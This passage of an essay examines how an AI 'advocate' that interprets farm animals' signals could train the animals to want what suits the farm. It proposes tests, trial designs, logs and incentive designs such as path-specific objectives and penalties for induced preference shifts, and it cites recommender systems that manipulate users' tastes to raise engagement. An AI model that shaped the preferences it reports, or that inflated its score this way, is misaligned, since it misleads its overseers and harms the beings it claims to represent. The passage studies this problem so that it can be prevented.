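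As a shortcut, Elster proposed that if someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, necessity can't have produced the want. This test counts against the egg producers, because their caged hens were not free to leave. But it doesn't rule out a preference trained with grain, because the cow by the feeder can walk out whenever the door is open.

Consistency also doesn't show that a preference is untrained. When Nicol's group offered hens the same pair of environments six times, the birds usually made the same choice at least five times. Their choices also tended to be transitive, so a hen that preferred A to B and B to C would usually choose A over C. This is good evidence that hens don't choose at random, but a well-trained hen could be just as consistent.

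### Who decides what is good for a hen?

The remaining test is whether the thing preferred is good for the animal, regardless of where the preference came from. For the honeyeaters, that depends on where the bird lives. In the zoo, a taste for zoo song is harmless. After release, it may leave a female with no mate, or paired with another zoo-bred bird, and Appleby and colleagues note that pairs of released birds have bred poorly. Breeding helps the species, but it may not be in the female's own interest, because nobody knows whether an unpaired honeyeater has a worse life.

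Nussbaum has the most developed answer. In *The Moral Status of Animals* (2018), she starts from the kind of life characteristic of a species. She credits the utilitarians with taking animal suffering seriously, and describes Peter Singer's version, which instead asks what would best satisfy the preferences of all sentient beings. A College of Charleston outline of *Frontiers of Justice*, titled *Martha Nussbaum*, lists some of what she thinks animals are entitled to, including physical activity, freedom from fear, rewarding company, a chance to enjoy light and air in peace, and freedom to act in ways typical of their kind.

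By this standard, a cow that never goes out is missing something, however often she presses "in". The standard is attractive for judging an advocate because grain can change what the cow asks for without changing what cows are like. An advocate scored on how much light, air and exercise she gets would gain nothing by training her to do without them.

Judging an animal's preferences by what is normal for its species lets someone overrule the animal. Three of the 16 hens in the 1978 experiment preferred wire to grass, and a strict follower of the species norm would put them on grass anyway. Crooked Timber's *Nussbaum on the Animals* (2006) quotes Nussbaum's own warning that people are "strongly biased in favor of our own power interests" when they judge how animals should live. An operator could dismiss an inconvenient request as merely adaptive, or as not typical of the species. The norm could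 even be used to dismiss an animal's wish to communicate. The outline *Martha Nussbaum* describes learning some language as a "frill" for chimpanzees, since they flourish in their own communities without it. But language might matter to a chimpanzee that had learned to ask for things with symbols and was upset when the symbols disappeared.

In an interview with Boston Review, Nussbaum says that animals tell us all the time what they want and that we should listen, as we do with small children. OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals*, a review of her later book, describes her aim as letting animals flourish by their own lights. It is less clear which takes priority when a particular animal's wishes conflict with the norm for its species.

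An individual's preference can conflict with its species' usual preference, at least in hens. Paul, Browne and colleagues (*Assessing animal welfare*) kept hens for months in conditions that most hens like or in conditions that most dislike, then tested each bird's own preference, which sometimes differed from the majority's. Hens foraged more and had a lower pulse during handling when their housing matched either the majority's preference or their own. Leg bones were stronger in hens whose housing matched the majority's preference, while blood glucose was lower, which suggests less stress, in those whose housing matched their own. The results did not combine into a single measure of welfare, so neither the species' usual preference nor the individual's is a safe guide alone.

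Dos Santos proposes a compromise, arguing that welfare consists in getting what one wants but that biological needs should decide which wants count. A horse that copes well in a harsh climate but is always hungry and shivering lives naturally and still suffers, so living naturally can't be all that matters for its welfare. A want that harms the animal, like a cow's desire for too much grain, doesn't count. This standard would stop an advocate from training animals to harm themselves, but it would do less to prevent training that is merely convenient. If a cow has come to like living indoors and stays healthy there, her desire to stay would count under this standard.

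Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka put more trust in the individual. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that domesticated animals belong to a society they share with humans and should count as citizens. They compare these animals to people with severe intellectual disabilities, who can often show what they want to someone who knows them well and take part in decisions with that person's help. They call this dependent agency. They also doubt that the species is the right standard for an animal that has always lived among humans, since a dog, for example, may care more about its human family than about other dogs.

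Donaldson and Kymlicka's view may suit an advocate too well, because a helper who interprets an animal every day is also well placed to shape it. They accept that young animals have to learn some things to live with people, such as not to bite, and they distinguish this basic socialisation from training an animal for a job that humans want done. Teaching the cows not to crowd a door could be either. It keeps them out of the way of a machine, which is reasonable to ask of anyone who shares a building, but it also ended their access to pasture.

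### Can an animal say no?

Work on animal agency starts from what animals do unprompted. In *Animals in Our Midst*, Bovenkerk and Keulartz describe a goose in Cincinnati that tapped on the door of a police car. The officers offered her food, but she ignored it and kept tapping. She walked off and came back to tap again, until they followed her to a gosling tangled in string. This is only an anecdote, and geese near car parks see plenty of people. But she turned down food, which usually satisfies a goose, and no one had taught her to ask for help.

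In *Interspecies Justice* (2021), Richard Healey and Angie Pepper argue that animals sometimes have a right to decide what happens to them. Animals can't consent, because they don't understand what they would be agreeing to, but they can go along with something or resist it. Healey and Pepper think an animal's assent or dissent can affect whether we may touch, hold or bathe it.

It is easy to train an animal to assent. Many zoos teach animals to hold out an arm or tail for a blood sample in return for food, and let them walk away if they don't want to take part. This is surely better than using a net or a dart. Still, an animal that holds out its arm may only want the food. We learn more when an animal refuses, because it gives up the food by doing so.

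An advocate that respected every refusal could still end up with animals that never refuse. Seligman's dogs had stopped trying to escape, and the hypothetical cow whose "out" presses never worked came to press both buttons equally often. An animal's silence can count as assent only if the animal has refused before and found that refusing worked.

### Representatives who shape the people they represent

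Political theorists have met a version of this problem with voters. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Michael Saward describes representation as a claim, made to an audience, that a certain figure stands for a group. The claim includes a picture of that group. A politician who speaks for "hard-working families" is partly inventing them. Saward calls the picture the object and the actual people the referent. By contrast, the traditional view is that voters have their preferences first and a representative carries them to parliament.

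The software company claims to the farmer that its product speaks for the herd. The product describes the 80 cows as a herd in which nine want to go out. That picture is a misreading if it doesn't match the cows, but signal shaping can change what the cows want so that it does.

Lisa Disch, in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), argues that this second process is normal in a democracy. Research on public opinion suggests that people form many of their political preferences in response to what politicians and campaigners tell them. A representative therefore can't simply follow wishes voters already had, and representation isn't bad just because leaders influenced what voters want. Disch would judge it by how far the system invites the people represented to object.

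An AI advocate can't be at fault merely because it affected a cow, since the farmer's routine shapes her even without an advocate.

But Disch's defence depends on conditions that voters often have and cows lack. A voter can hear a rival politician describe the same group differently, and can say "that isn't me". A cow never hears what is reported about her and experiences only the consequences, usually from one advocate that works for one farm. If she gets grain as a result, the behaviours she uses to object may fade. All representation may involve some shaping, but very little limits it when animals are represented.

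### Honeyguides and quolls

In parts of Africa, people and wild birds have shaped each other's signals for generations, to the benefit of both. The greater honeyguide eats beeswax and knows where bees nest, and humans can open the nests with smoke and axes. The bird chatters at a honey-hunter and flies from tree to tree until they reach the bees, and hunters have calls to attract the bird. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested the call of Yao hunters in Mozambique, a trill followed by a grunt. It raised the chance of being guided by a bird from about 33% with other sounds to 66%, and the chance of being shown a nest from about 16% to 54%.

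Honeyguides appear to learn the local call. Hadza hunters in Tanzania whistle to the birds, while Yao hunters in Mozambique use a different call. *Culturally Determined Interspecies Communication Between Humans and Honeyguides* (Spottiswoode and Wood, 2023) found that honeyguides in Tanzania were over three times as likely to cooperate in response to the Hadza whistle as to the Yao call, and that those in Mozambique were nearly twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the whistle. The hunters had taught the birds which sound meant a willing partner, but the birds already wanted wax, and a honeyguide that gets nothing from people can eat something else.

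Even here, one side can take advantage. Wood and colleagues (2014) report in *Mutualism and Manipulation in Hadza–Honeyguide Interactions* that Hadza hunters often hide, bury or burn the leftover comb so that the bird stays hungry and guides them again. Yao hunters tend to leave wax out for the bird. A count of guiding calls could make the Hadza's birds seem more eager to cooperate, even if they called more mainly because they were hungrier.

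Researchers tried to change what northern quolls, small Australian marsupial predators, want to eat. Quolls eat frogs and toads, and the cane toad, which humans brought to Australia, is poisonous enough to kill them. In *Conditioned Taste Aversion Enhances the Survival of an Endangered Predator Imperilled by a Toxic Invader*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) gave captive quolls a dead toad too small to kill them, laced with a chemical that made them feel sick. After release, the trained quolls survived longer than untrained ones, some of which died soon after attacking their first toad.

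This training was deliberate and unpleasant, and the quolls had no say in it. It still seems plainly right, partly because it benefits them and partly because of what it teaches. A quoll that avoids toads has learned something true about toads that it could not have found out safely for itself. If the biologists left, toads would still be poisonous. A virtual fence teaches a cow that crossing a certain line in the grass hurts, which is true only while the collar is working. The cow by the feeder has likewise learned where the farm drops grain, but nothing about the pasture.

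One useful question about any training is whether the lesson would still be true without the trainer, though the answer does not settle everything. When zoos began teaching young honeyeaters the full Blue Mountains song, most males at the release site still sang it. That is no longer true, and it will be true again only if the zoo birds succeed. A fence that keeps cattle off a cliff may also be good for them, even though the line is artificial.

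### How to ask, and what to ask for

One appealing rule is that an advocate may teach an animal how to ask but never what to ask for. The horses that learned to touch a board for a blanket, for example, already felt hot or cold, and the boards gave them a way to show it.

The formula for the cow with two buttons makes the rule more exact. Her choice depends only on the difference between *V*ᵢₙ and *V*ₒᵤₜ. If she gets the same treat *t* for either answer, the difference is

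(*V*ᵢₙ + *t*) − (*V*ₒᵤₜ + *t*) = *V*ᵢₙ − *V*ₒᵤₜ

and she presses "in" 12% of the time, as she did before. Equal effort cancels in the same way. Lessons that add the same amount to every answer have taught her only how to ask.

A small design choice can break the rule. Suppose the "out" button is stiff, and the effort of pressing it cancels the value she gets from half an hour on pasture, which is 0.5. Then *V*ₒᵤₜ falls from 1 to 0.5, and she presses each button half the time. Nobody taught her to want the barn, and the engineer thinks of the button as just a way to ask.

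The choice of buttons also limits what an animal can ask for, as with the dogs whose boards had no button for food. If Dawkins had offered hens only the cage and the indoor pen, the result would have been true, and convenient for egg producers. An advocate that teaches an animal to ask only for cheap things doesn't change what the animal wants, but it keeps the farmer from hearing about the rest.

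The rule also assumes that the want exists before the signal. This is reasonable for an adult horse in the rain, but less so for a dolphin that learns a whistle for a diver's toy and may come to care about toys because of the game. The assumption can fail altogether for young animals. In the honeyeater programme, the keepers wanted to give males a better way to court. But young females lived alongside the males and heard the same lessons, and Appleby and colleagues think this could lead them to prefer males that sing the wild song. If so, the lessons that taught males to court also shaped which males the females wanted. The researchers did not test the females' preferences.

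## How could such training be detected and prevented?

An advocate could break the rule of teaching animals only how to ask, and nobody would notice from the answers alone. A cow that presses "in" 88% of the time may like the barn or the treats that come with the button. To find out which, someone has to change what she gets for her answers or the conditions in which she gives them, or compare her with cows that have never had an advocate.

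### Withdrawing the treats

The cow in the earlier example values an hour outside at 1 and an hour indoors at 0.5. Treats worth 1 after every "in" press have raised what she expects from that button, *V*ᵢₙ, to 1.5. Suppose the farmer unplugs the treat dispenser. Each "in" press now brings her only 0.5, and *V*ᵢₙ again moves a tenth of the way towards what she gets. After *n* unrewarded "in" presses,

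*V*ᵢₙ = 0.5 + 0.9ⁿ

Her probability of pressing "in" falls from 88% to 48% after seven of these presses and to 18% after 20. It eventually returns to 12%, its level before the treats. The first seven presses take about 10 requests on average, and the next 13 take about 48 because she presses "in" less often. At one request an hour, the test lasts about two and a half days. A cow that preferred the barn for its own sake would have kept pressing "in".

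The farmer could instead leave the dispenser on and give the same treat for both buttons. The cow's probability of pressing "in" then passes through the same values at a different pace. It takes about 30 requests to fall to 48%, because at first she seldom presses "out" and so seldom gets the new treat. It then takes only 19 more to fall to 18%. This seems the better test, since it is slightly quicker and the cow loses nothing.

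Real cows won't follow the formula exactly. Animals that were rewarded with food only occasionally usually keep trying for longer once the food stops, because they are used to runs of failures. A test of two or three days could easily miss an advocate that had rewarded one "in" press in five. The tester also has to disconnect the advocate from every gate and feeder, or a capable AI could replace the treats with another reward.

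A third option is to devalue the reward, as psychologists call it, by making the treat less attractive, for instance by letting the cow eat her fill of it beforehand. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then made them feel sick after eating the pellets. When the rats next had the lever, they pressed it less, even though no pellets came out that might have reminded them of the sickness, so they had evidently been pressing to get the pellets. But Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that rats rewarded for 500 presses, instead of 100, kept pressing regardless, because long training had made it a habit. A cow who had been given treats for a year might likewise keep pressing "in" when she no longer wanted the treat, and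 the tester would wrongly conclude that she liked the barn.

### Four cows in the rain

Treats are only one way to change a cow's answers. The table applies the same formula to four cows. The first has had no training, and the second gets treats for "in". Staff have refused the third cow's "out" requests for so long that both buttons seem the same to her. The fourth has come to like a comfortable barn and now values an hour indoors at 1.2 and an hour outside at 0.4. Rain takes 0.5 off the value of an hour outside. Each figure in the table is the share of "in" presses once the cow has had time to learn.

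| What changes | No training | Treats for "in" | "Out" refused | Tastes changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12% | 88% | 50% | 96% |
| Any treats stop | 12% | 12% | 50% | 96% |
| Staff grant every request | 12% | 88% | 12% | 96% |
| It rains | 50% | 98% | 50% | 99% |

The refused cow never got treats, so stopping them does not help her. She needs staff to start opening the door when she asks. After they grant seven of her "out" presses, her share of "in" presses falls from 50% to 26%.

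Answers that follow the weather are weaker evidence than they look, as the last row shows. Rain multiplies the odds of an "in" press by about seven for every cow except the refused one, so the cow with treats passes this check as easily as the untrained cow. Comparing answers with something the advocate doesn't control, such as the temperature or the amount of milk in the udder, can expose a button that no longer does anything, but not a reward that pushes every answer in the same direction. Similarly, the horses' answers tracked the cold closely but still seemed to depend on whether their owners had already put a blanket on them.

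Swapping the buttons' meanings deals with a different fault. When the "out" button was stiff, the untrained cow pressed each button half the time. If the farmer makes the stiff button mean "in" instead, her share of "in" presses drops to 2% once she has learned the change. Both figures are wrong, but their log odds, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), are 0 and −4, and the average of −2 corresponds to the correct 12%. A swap would not reveal the treats, because they would move to the other button along with the meaning "in".

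Testers can swap defaults in the same way, by asking a horse whether it wants a change on similar days with and without its blanket on. This would separate a habit of saying "no change" from a wish for warmth. It wouldn't undo slower effects, such as the thicker coat a horse may have grown after an autumn without a blanket.

Buttons also take almost no effort to press, so pressing one shows little about how much an animal cares. Researchers can learn more by making the animal work for what it wants. Von Keyserlingk and colleagues (2017), in *Dairy Cows Value Access to Pasture as Highly as Fresh Feed*, taught cows to push open a gate and added weight to it until they gave up. The cows worked as hard to reach pasture as to reach fresh feed. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of Fur-Farmed Mink*, had mink push weighted doors to reach various things and found that they worked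 hardest for a pool of water to swim in. When the researchers shut them out of the pool, a stress hormone in the mink's urine rose about as much as when they went without food. Nobody had trained this hormone response, so it makes the evidence from the mink's effort more convincing.

A weighted gate to pasture, with no grain on either side, would show that the cow given treats and the refused cow both still want to go out. A lame cow might fail to push it open however much she wanted grass. A cow whose tastes have changed would not try, but neither would a cow that had always liked the barn, and no test on that cow alone can show which of the two she is.

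### Herds that never met the advocate

To tell whether an AI advocate has changed what animals want, a tester needs to compare them with animals that haven't had one. Suppose 20 farms order an advocate, and a lottery decides which ten get it this year and which ten next year. At the end of the first year, the tester leaves the pasture door open on all 20 farms and records how much time the cows spend outside. The lottery matters because farms that are keen to buy early may differ in other ways, such as having better pasture.

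The number of herds matters more than the number of cows, because cows in one barn share a feeder and copy each other. If ordinary herds differ from one another with a standard deviation *s*, a trial with *n* herds in each group will usually detect an effect of about

2.8 × *s* × √(2 / *n*)

where "usually" means four times in five. With *s* at 10 percentage points and ten herds in each group, the trial would detect a shift of about 13 points. Detecting a shift of 5 points would take about 63 herds in each group. One farmer can't do this, but a company with a thousand customers could.

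Such a trial can reveal a change in taste that tests on individual cows would all miss, but it can miss changes that affect both groups. If all 20 barns have an indoor feeder because the equipment maker found that design easier to sell, the two groups will look alike. Wild animals may also pass a change on to the comparison group, just as some Kent Island sparrows passed the broadcast songs on to others. And a difference between the groups doesn't show that the advocate did harm. Cows with an advocate might spend more time outside because it got them through the door often enough to learn to graze.

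A cheaper safeguard might be to have a second reader with no stake in the answer, such as a university laboratory, listen to the same recordings as the advocate. The second reader may well catch mistakes in translation but is much less likely to catch signal shaping, because the trained cow really does press "in", and an honest reader will report that she does.

The second reader becomes more useful if it asks its own questions. The finches that sang for films learned which colour on the screen meant that films were available, and changed their singing accordingly. A cow may also learn that only the advocate's buttons bring treats. A stranger who leads her to a fork between barn and pasture, with no feeder in sight, might then get a different answer, which would be a good reason to investigate. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because a cow whose tastes have changed would give everyone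 the same answer.

### Songs and tastes with no reward to withdraw

Stopping a reward exposes training only if the reward sustains the behaviour. The Kent Island sparrows got no reward for the songs they learned from loudspeakers, yet they kept them for life. A researcher who switched off the loudspeakers and waited a month would have heard the same songs and could have mistaken them for the birds' own tradition.

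Tastes formed by an animal's upbringing raise a similar problem. If a heifer that grew up indoors values an hour outside at only 0.3, she will press "in" 69% of the time even without treats. Swapping the buttons doesn't change her preference, and she won't push a weighted gate to reach pasture. The obvious remedy is to let her live with both options for some weeks, because hens from battery cages came to prefer an outdoor run once they were used to it. If she still chooses the barn after that, she may like it, or she may have met grass too late to learn to enjoy it. Only heifers raised differently could help settle which explanation is right.

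This kind of evidence has to exist before the advocate arrives, like the archive of old songs on Kent Island. An advocate could also mark its sounds, as the researchers there did with their foreign notes. Dolphin Whispers, which plays digital whistles to dolphins, already does something similar for another reason. Its founder, Julio Raldúa Veuthey, says in Wild Animal Initiative's *AI is learning to talk to wild animals* (2025) that the whistles should be recognisable as artificial so that the dolphins don't mistake them for another dolphin's. If a dolphin later started making one of those whistles itself, the whistle's origin would be clear, although the mark wouldn't stop the dolphin from learning it.

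### Separating the reader from the feeder

Designers can also try to remove the incentive to influence the animals. A simple step is to have one system read the cow's signals and another control the treats, gates and loudspeakers. The system that reads the signals then can't learn to make cows easier to please by giving them grain.

But its reports still have consequences. The imaginary dairy barn already had this separation, and the number of cows at the door still fell. Separation protects the cows from an AI that learns to train them, but a farm can still train them by accident.

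Designers can also separate people's feedback from the AI's actions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an earlier proposal called decoupled approval, in which a person rates a different action from the one the AI has just taken. A keeper might rate the advocate's suggestion to open the door while the advocate does something else. Whatever the advocate's action does to the cow or the keeper then can't systematically improve the rating of that action. However, the keeper has to judge suggestions without seeing how they turn out.

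### Scoring against what the animal used to want

Carey and colleagues suggest a remedy for the social media system that is rewarded for the clicks it gets. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions would then earn the system no extra reward.

Designers could build such a model of the cow before she got any treats, when she pressed "out" 88% of the time. The advocate's score for each hour would be the predicted chance that she would have asked for what it gave her, minus 0.5 if she was outside. An hour outside would score 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38 and an hour indoors 0.12, whatever she pressed. The advocate would gain nothing from giving her treats, but it would also gain nothing from following her answers. Its best policy would be to send her out every hour, including the one in eight when she would have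 preferred to stay in. A better model could allow for rain or tiredness, but the advocate would still be acting on the model's predictions instead of the cow's answers.

The model must also be free of the influence it is meant to prevent. Carey and colleagues propose learning it from users who have each seen only one post. For animals, that would mean asking each one a single question. Dawkins's battery hens show the danger. Their first choices favoured the cage, and a model based on those choices would have preserved a preference the hens soon lost.

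Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing preferences, call a related problem lock-in. They imagine a man, Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If the AI first measures Bob's preferences after he has become one, and treats them as the standard, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to draw him back if he loses interest. Measuring again periodically may not help, because Bob will sincerely ask for more. Similarly, a farm that installed its AI advocate in March, after the animals had spent the winter indoors eating grain, could lock in a liking for the barn.

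Freezing the model of an animal's preferences also stops the advocate from learning about genuine changes. A cow may go lame with age and come to prefer a soft bed to a long walk without anyone having manipulated her. An advocate that relied on her earlier preferences would keep sending her out.

### Penalising changes in taste

Designers could let preferences change but penalise the AI for changes it caused. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this on simulated users. They first trained a neural network on 7,500 short histories of what users had seen and chosen, to predict how preferences would change under an unreleased recommender. A designer could then check the recommender's likely effect on users before releasing it.

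The researchers used two standards for acceptable change. One was the tastes users started with, and the other was the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers treated as roughly "natural" change. The penalised recommender had to choose items that users would enjoy by both standards as well as by their tastes at the time.

A recommender that planned ahead without a penalty scored 7.49 for engagement, but its choices scored −0.08 by the users' original tastes and −1.09 by their "natural" tastes. It had changed people's tastes so that they enjoyed things they would otherwise have disliked. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, while the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57.

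In reality, nobody can look up a user's true tastes, so the researchers also used the trained network to score the recommenders. It overrated the manipulative one, giving it 1.28 and 2.05 instead of −0.08 and −1.09, but still ranked the penalised one higher. These results show that the method can work in an artificial world where the researchers made some tastes more profitable than others, but they don't show that it would work on people or cows.

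Farm animals are harder to assess because there is nothing natural to compare them with. The wild ancestor of cattle, for example, died out in the 17th century. The closest equivalent of random recommendations would be an advocate that opened the gate at random, but a cow would soon learn that her buttons did nothing and would look as indifferent as the cow whose requests were refused. Using the farm's old routine as the standard would preserve whatever habits that routine had taught her. Zoos can sometimes compare their animals with a wild population, but the wild honeyeaters' song changed while zoos were teaching the old one.

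### Ignoring one path to the score

Farquhar and colleagues take another approach. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do damage by steering it. People's political beliefs are one example, and what a cow wants could be another. They would train an AI to maximise only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. When scoring the AI, the designers replace the delicate part's real state with an estimate of what it would have been if the AI had taken some default action.

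For the cow with two buttons, the advocate's score would assume that she pressed "in" 12% of the time, as she did without treats. If each treat takes *c* off the score, the advocate would score 0.56 − 0.12*c* by giving treats and 0.56 by giving none. Under the ordinary score, giving treats was better for the advocate as long as *c* was below 0.43. Under this one, it is worse whenever *c* is above zero. If *c* is zero, the two policies tie, and the advocate has no reason either to train the cow or to avoid training her.

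Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water to clear the path, while an agent with the new objective goes the long way round. If the person has already fallen in by accident, though, the second agent takes the short path. By the same logic, an advocate with this objective would not set out to make cows fond of the barn, but if the farm's own feeder had already done so, the advocate would take advantage of that to save the cost of pasture.

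They also tested the objective in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the drift in readers' tastes but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed readers' tastes somewhat. They also tested the remedy that Krueger and colleagues had tried, which was to move the programs between copies of the environment. This looked good at first but led to more drift by the end, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

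Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that an AI that isn't trying to steer it is unlikely to harm it by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are used to influence from many directions. But most of the influence on a cow comes from one farm, and the barn's technician changed how much the cows wanted pasture without meaning to. Designers would also need a good simulation of the cow, because experiments alone can't in general show what she would have wanted at each later step.

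The strictest option is the rule in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which forbids any action that the individual might rate below inaction in some state of mind they could reach. The rule kept a pasture-loving cow out of the barn, but if she already lived there, it would forbid the advocate to let her out. Leaving would gain her 0.5 an hour by her present tastes but lose her 0.8 an hour by the tastes she might acquire if she stayed. The advocate could still offer things she would welcome under any of these tastes, such as cleaner water. But on a farm where doing nothing means keeping the door closed, the rule mostly protects the farm's routine.

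Kanwal and Tran would accept changes in preferences that people endorse on reflection, that rest on accurate beliefs and that stay within limits on manipulation. Cows can't endorse a change on reflection, so somebody else would have to set the limits on manipulation.

### Guidelines for talking to animals

People who study animal communication have begun to write such limits down. The best-known set is the PEPP Framework (Prepare, Engage, Prevent and Protect). The More-Than-Human Life (MOTH) Program at New York University's law school developed it with Project CETI, a group that uses AI to study sperm whales. The MOTH Program's *Technology & Ecology* says the final version, published in November 2025, has twelve principles and draws on sources including children's rights, Indigenous rights and rules for wildlife research.

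Bioneers' *Listening Is Not Neutral* summarises the four parts. Researchers should prepare by settling the scientific design and oversight first, and engage by consulting widely, including with Indigenous people who know the animals. To prevent harm, whoever introduces a risk has to justify it. To protect animals, researchers should put the animals' autonomy, dignity and best interests at the centre. An earlier draft was more specific about autonomy. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Listening to the more-than-human world*, it said that the technology must not restrict animals' ability to direct their own lives free from undue "manipulation, or control". Animals should take part voluntarily, and researchers should stop if they see signs of coercion, unwillingness or distress.

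Those signs would not have protected any of the animals in the examples above. The cow with treats takes part eagerly, and the zebra finch that hears bursts of noise sings about as much as usual. Rules of this kind are better suited to frightening or painful mistakes. Mongabay's *Scientists call for ethics rules as AI fuels animal communication research* (2026) describes researchers who played a dead elephant's recorded call to its family. The family called and searched for it, and the dead elephant's daughter went on calling for days.

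Ethicists have focused on sounds like these. In *Dr. Doolittle uses AI*, Ryan and Bossert (2024) support using AI to listen to whales, for example to divert ships, but object to using it to speak to them. Humpback songs change every year and spread between populations, and Ryan and Bossert repeat the biologist Christian Rutz's warning that whales might take up a machine-composed phrase. They also fear that confusing calls could separate whales from their group or lead them ashore. These harms are hypothetical, although the Kent Island sparrows did learn songs from loudspeakers.

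The distinction between listening and speaking makes sense for a hydrophone in the open sea. It works less well for an advocate, because if somebody opens a door in response to its reports, the advocate has changed the herd's behaviour without making a sound.

Other warnings concern deliberate misuse. Wild Animal Initiative mentions that people could use AI to lure whales towards noisy tour boats or fish into nets, and Mongabay adds military programmes to the possible users. Faunalytics' *The Ethics Of Using AI To Talk To Animals* raises the concern closest to the case of the contented herd in the barn, that translation could obscure suffering on factory farms. Leonie Bossert told Wild Animal Initiative that AI should not serve industries that systematically overlook animals' interest in avoiding suffering and staying alive. Following that advice would probably rule out an advocate on any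 farm that sends its cows to slaughter. The advocate then couldn't train the cows, but the farmer still would, and the cows would have nobody to speak for them.

### Which rules bind anyone?

PEPP is voluntary, so a company that sells pet translators does not have to follow it. David Gruber, the founder of Project CETI, told Mongabay that shared standards could lead to enforceable international rules, and the framework's authors point out that many human rights norms began as non-binding principles. *Building the Future of Interspecies Communication* mentions a virtual workshop on the framework for one research community, which is a sign of interest. But Project CETI also develops the technology, so it has a reason to favor rules it can accept.

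OpenGlobalRights slightly overstates the case, at least for the sea, when it says that no laws or principles govern these technologies beyond oversight by animal care committees, which review research at universities and similar institutions. In the United States, the Marine Mammal Protection Act forbids harassing whales and dolphins, which includes acts that could disrupt their feeding, nursing or breeding, and researchers generally need a permit for playback. On land, a dairy farm that uses a commercial advocate on its own cows is not doing research, so a committee would normally have no say. Welfare laws may require the farm to feed and house the cows properly, but they don't regulate how it obtains the cows' opinions.

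The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025, but the ban covers AI that distorts people's behaviour. PEPP's principles against manipulation come nearest to covering animals. However, as its authors and Bioneers describe them, these principles treat manipulation as a harm to the animal, not also as a reason to doubt the interpreter's reports. Neither these principles nor the ethicists' proposals call for a test of whether an interpreter has changed the signals it interprets.

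### Exposure limits, logs and money

Some existing practices could help prevent such training. Dolphin Whispers plays its whistles only in structured tests and repeats them as little as possible. In the sparrow experiment, nearly all the learners chose a song that they had heard both in their first summer and in the following spring, so a rule against playing the same song to the same young birds in both seasons would probably have prevented most of the learning. Other species would need other limits, and biologists don't yet know what most of them should be. Strict limits also make it harder to find out what a call means, because that usually takes repeated playback.

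Interaction logs would help more on a farm. A useful log would record every request, what the animal got, how long it waited, every sound the advocate played and every change to the software. An outsider who didn't know how the AI worked could then see that "in" presses brought a treat and "out" presses did not, or that staff had refused every request for pasture. The log should cover each animal separately, since the chatbots that learned to manipulate only a few of their users looked normal on average. It would still not include anything outside the system, such as a farmhand who always scratches the cows by the feeder.

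Publishing these logs is riskier for wild animals, because poachers could use them. The draft principles that OpenGlobalRights describes call for a balance between openness and protection from "cyber-poaching", and delaying publication or giving only vague locations might be enough. *A call for CARE in animal behaviour*, a set of guidelines from 2025, would make funders and publishers share responsibility for the ethics of animal research and would have researchers evaluate their work's long-term effects. Journals could refuse papers that come without a log, but this would not affect companies that never publish papers.

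Bioneers notes that funders influence which safeguards get priority. To keep farms from favouring advocates whose cows ask for little, a levy on all dairy farms could pay for the advocates, a lottery could assign them, and their contracts could bar farms from ending them early. The people who ran the fund would have their own interests, such as avoiding disputes or keeping a steady supply of problems to solve. The farm would also still own the feeder, so someone from outside would have to visit occasionally, put grain on both sides of the door, and see which way the cows went.
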